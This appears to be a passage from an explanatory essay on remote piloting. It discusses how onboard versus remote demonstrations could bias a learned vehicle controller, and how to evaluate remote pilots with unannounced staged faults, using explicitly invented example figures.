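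Suppose 30% of pilots aboard an aircraft continue into doubtful weather, compared with 55% of remote pilots. If a company collects 1,000 demonstrations aboard and 9,000 remotely, the pilots continue in 52.5% of them. A program that copied this pattern would behave much like the remote pilots, so if the company later used it to carry passengers, it could take risks suited only to an empty aircraft.

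The opposite mistake is also possible. Pilots aboard might teach the program to head for an airfield beyond a town because they need to survive. In an empty aircraft, the same choice would endanger the town without saving anyone.

This is inferred from how people behave, not from results with a trained system. The inference is reasonable because people control vehicles differently in different settings. In another experiment, Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues found that people tended to go more slowly when driving remotely but changed steering direction more often. They also turned the wheel further when weaving between cones, which increased the car's sideways acceleration. A program that copied these drivers might drive slowly and jerkily rather than boldly.

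Simulation can distort demonstrations too. In the quadcopter experiment by Robuffo Giordano and colleagues, people without motion cues took an average of 45 seconds to finish with the simulated aircraft and 67 seconds with the real one. The researchers attributed the difference to the real camera's slower and less reliable video. The engine-noise results suggest that drivers in a quiet simulator might also choose higher speeds than they would in a real car.

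Engineers could label each demonstration with the operator's location, view, control delay and reason for the trip. They could then decide how much risk the new vehicle should take, instead of copying an average of the demonstrations. Collecting more demonstrations aboard would help engineers compare onboard and remote operators, but it would expose people to the danger that remote operation was meant to avoid.

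### Testing with failures nobody expects

Hobbs and Shively say in *Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft* that it should be possible to check whether a design meets the intent of a guideline. For a system that relies on a remote operator, that means staging unannounced failures during ordinary work and recording whether operators notice and stop them.

A hypothetical company has 30 pilots who each supervise four uncrewed cargo aircraft. On rare occasions, a pilot's console replaces one of the real aircraft with a simulated copy, while a second pilot takes over the real one. The copy then develops a fault. The pilots have agreed to these tests but don't know when they will happen, and a test ends immediately if any real aircraft needs help.

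Each pilot faces ten staged faults over a year. Five are engine failures near a town that trigger an alarm. The other five involve ice that builds up without an alarm and will make the aircraft uncontrollable after six minutes. The company also watches periods with no fault to count unnecessary interventions. It records when the pilot notices each fault, when they act and whether the action works.

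Suppose the pilots respond to the alarm in all 150 engine failures but notice the ice in time in only 84 of the 150 icing tests. They prevent a crash in 80 of those 84. The other 70 icing tests end in a crash, 66 of them because the pilot didn't notice the ice in time. The company should therefore install an ice detector with an alarm before spending money on lessons about responsibility.

The engine failures test a different part of the pilot's judgement. The pilot can either try to reach a runway beyond the town, with an 80% chance of success, or ditch in the sea. The company runs these 150 tests with its standard display, then repeats them the following year with a display that marks people on the ground. The table shows the results, which are invented.

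| Display | Tried for the runway | Ditched | Aircraft lost | Crashes in the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| People on the ground marked | 25 | 125 | 130 | 5 |

With the new display, aircraft losses rose from 70 to 130, but crashes in the town fell from 20 to 5. Using the earlier values of 50 units for an aircraft and 400 for harm in the town, and ignoring the small risk to people at sea, the total loss fell from 11,500 units to 8,500. The company would miss this improvement and reject the display if it counted only lost aircraft. The pilots may have improved through practice in the first year, so a better comparison would give each display to a random half of them at the same time.

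Even ten staged faults a year could keep pilots more alert than real faults would, if real faults are much rarer. A company that wants to rely on the results of these tests should analyze each pilot's first test separately and keep running the tests. It must also ensure that pilots treat every fault as real, because a pilot who assumes a fire is another test may respond too late.
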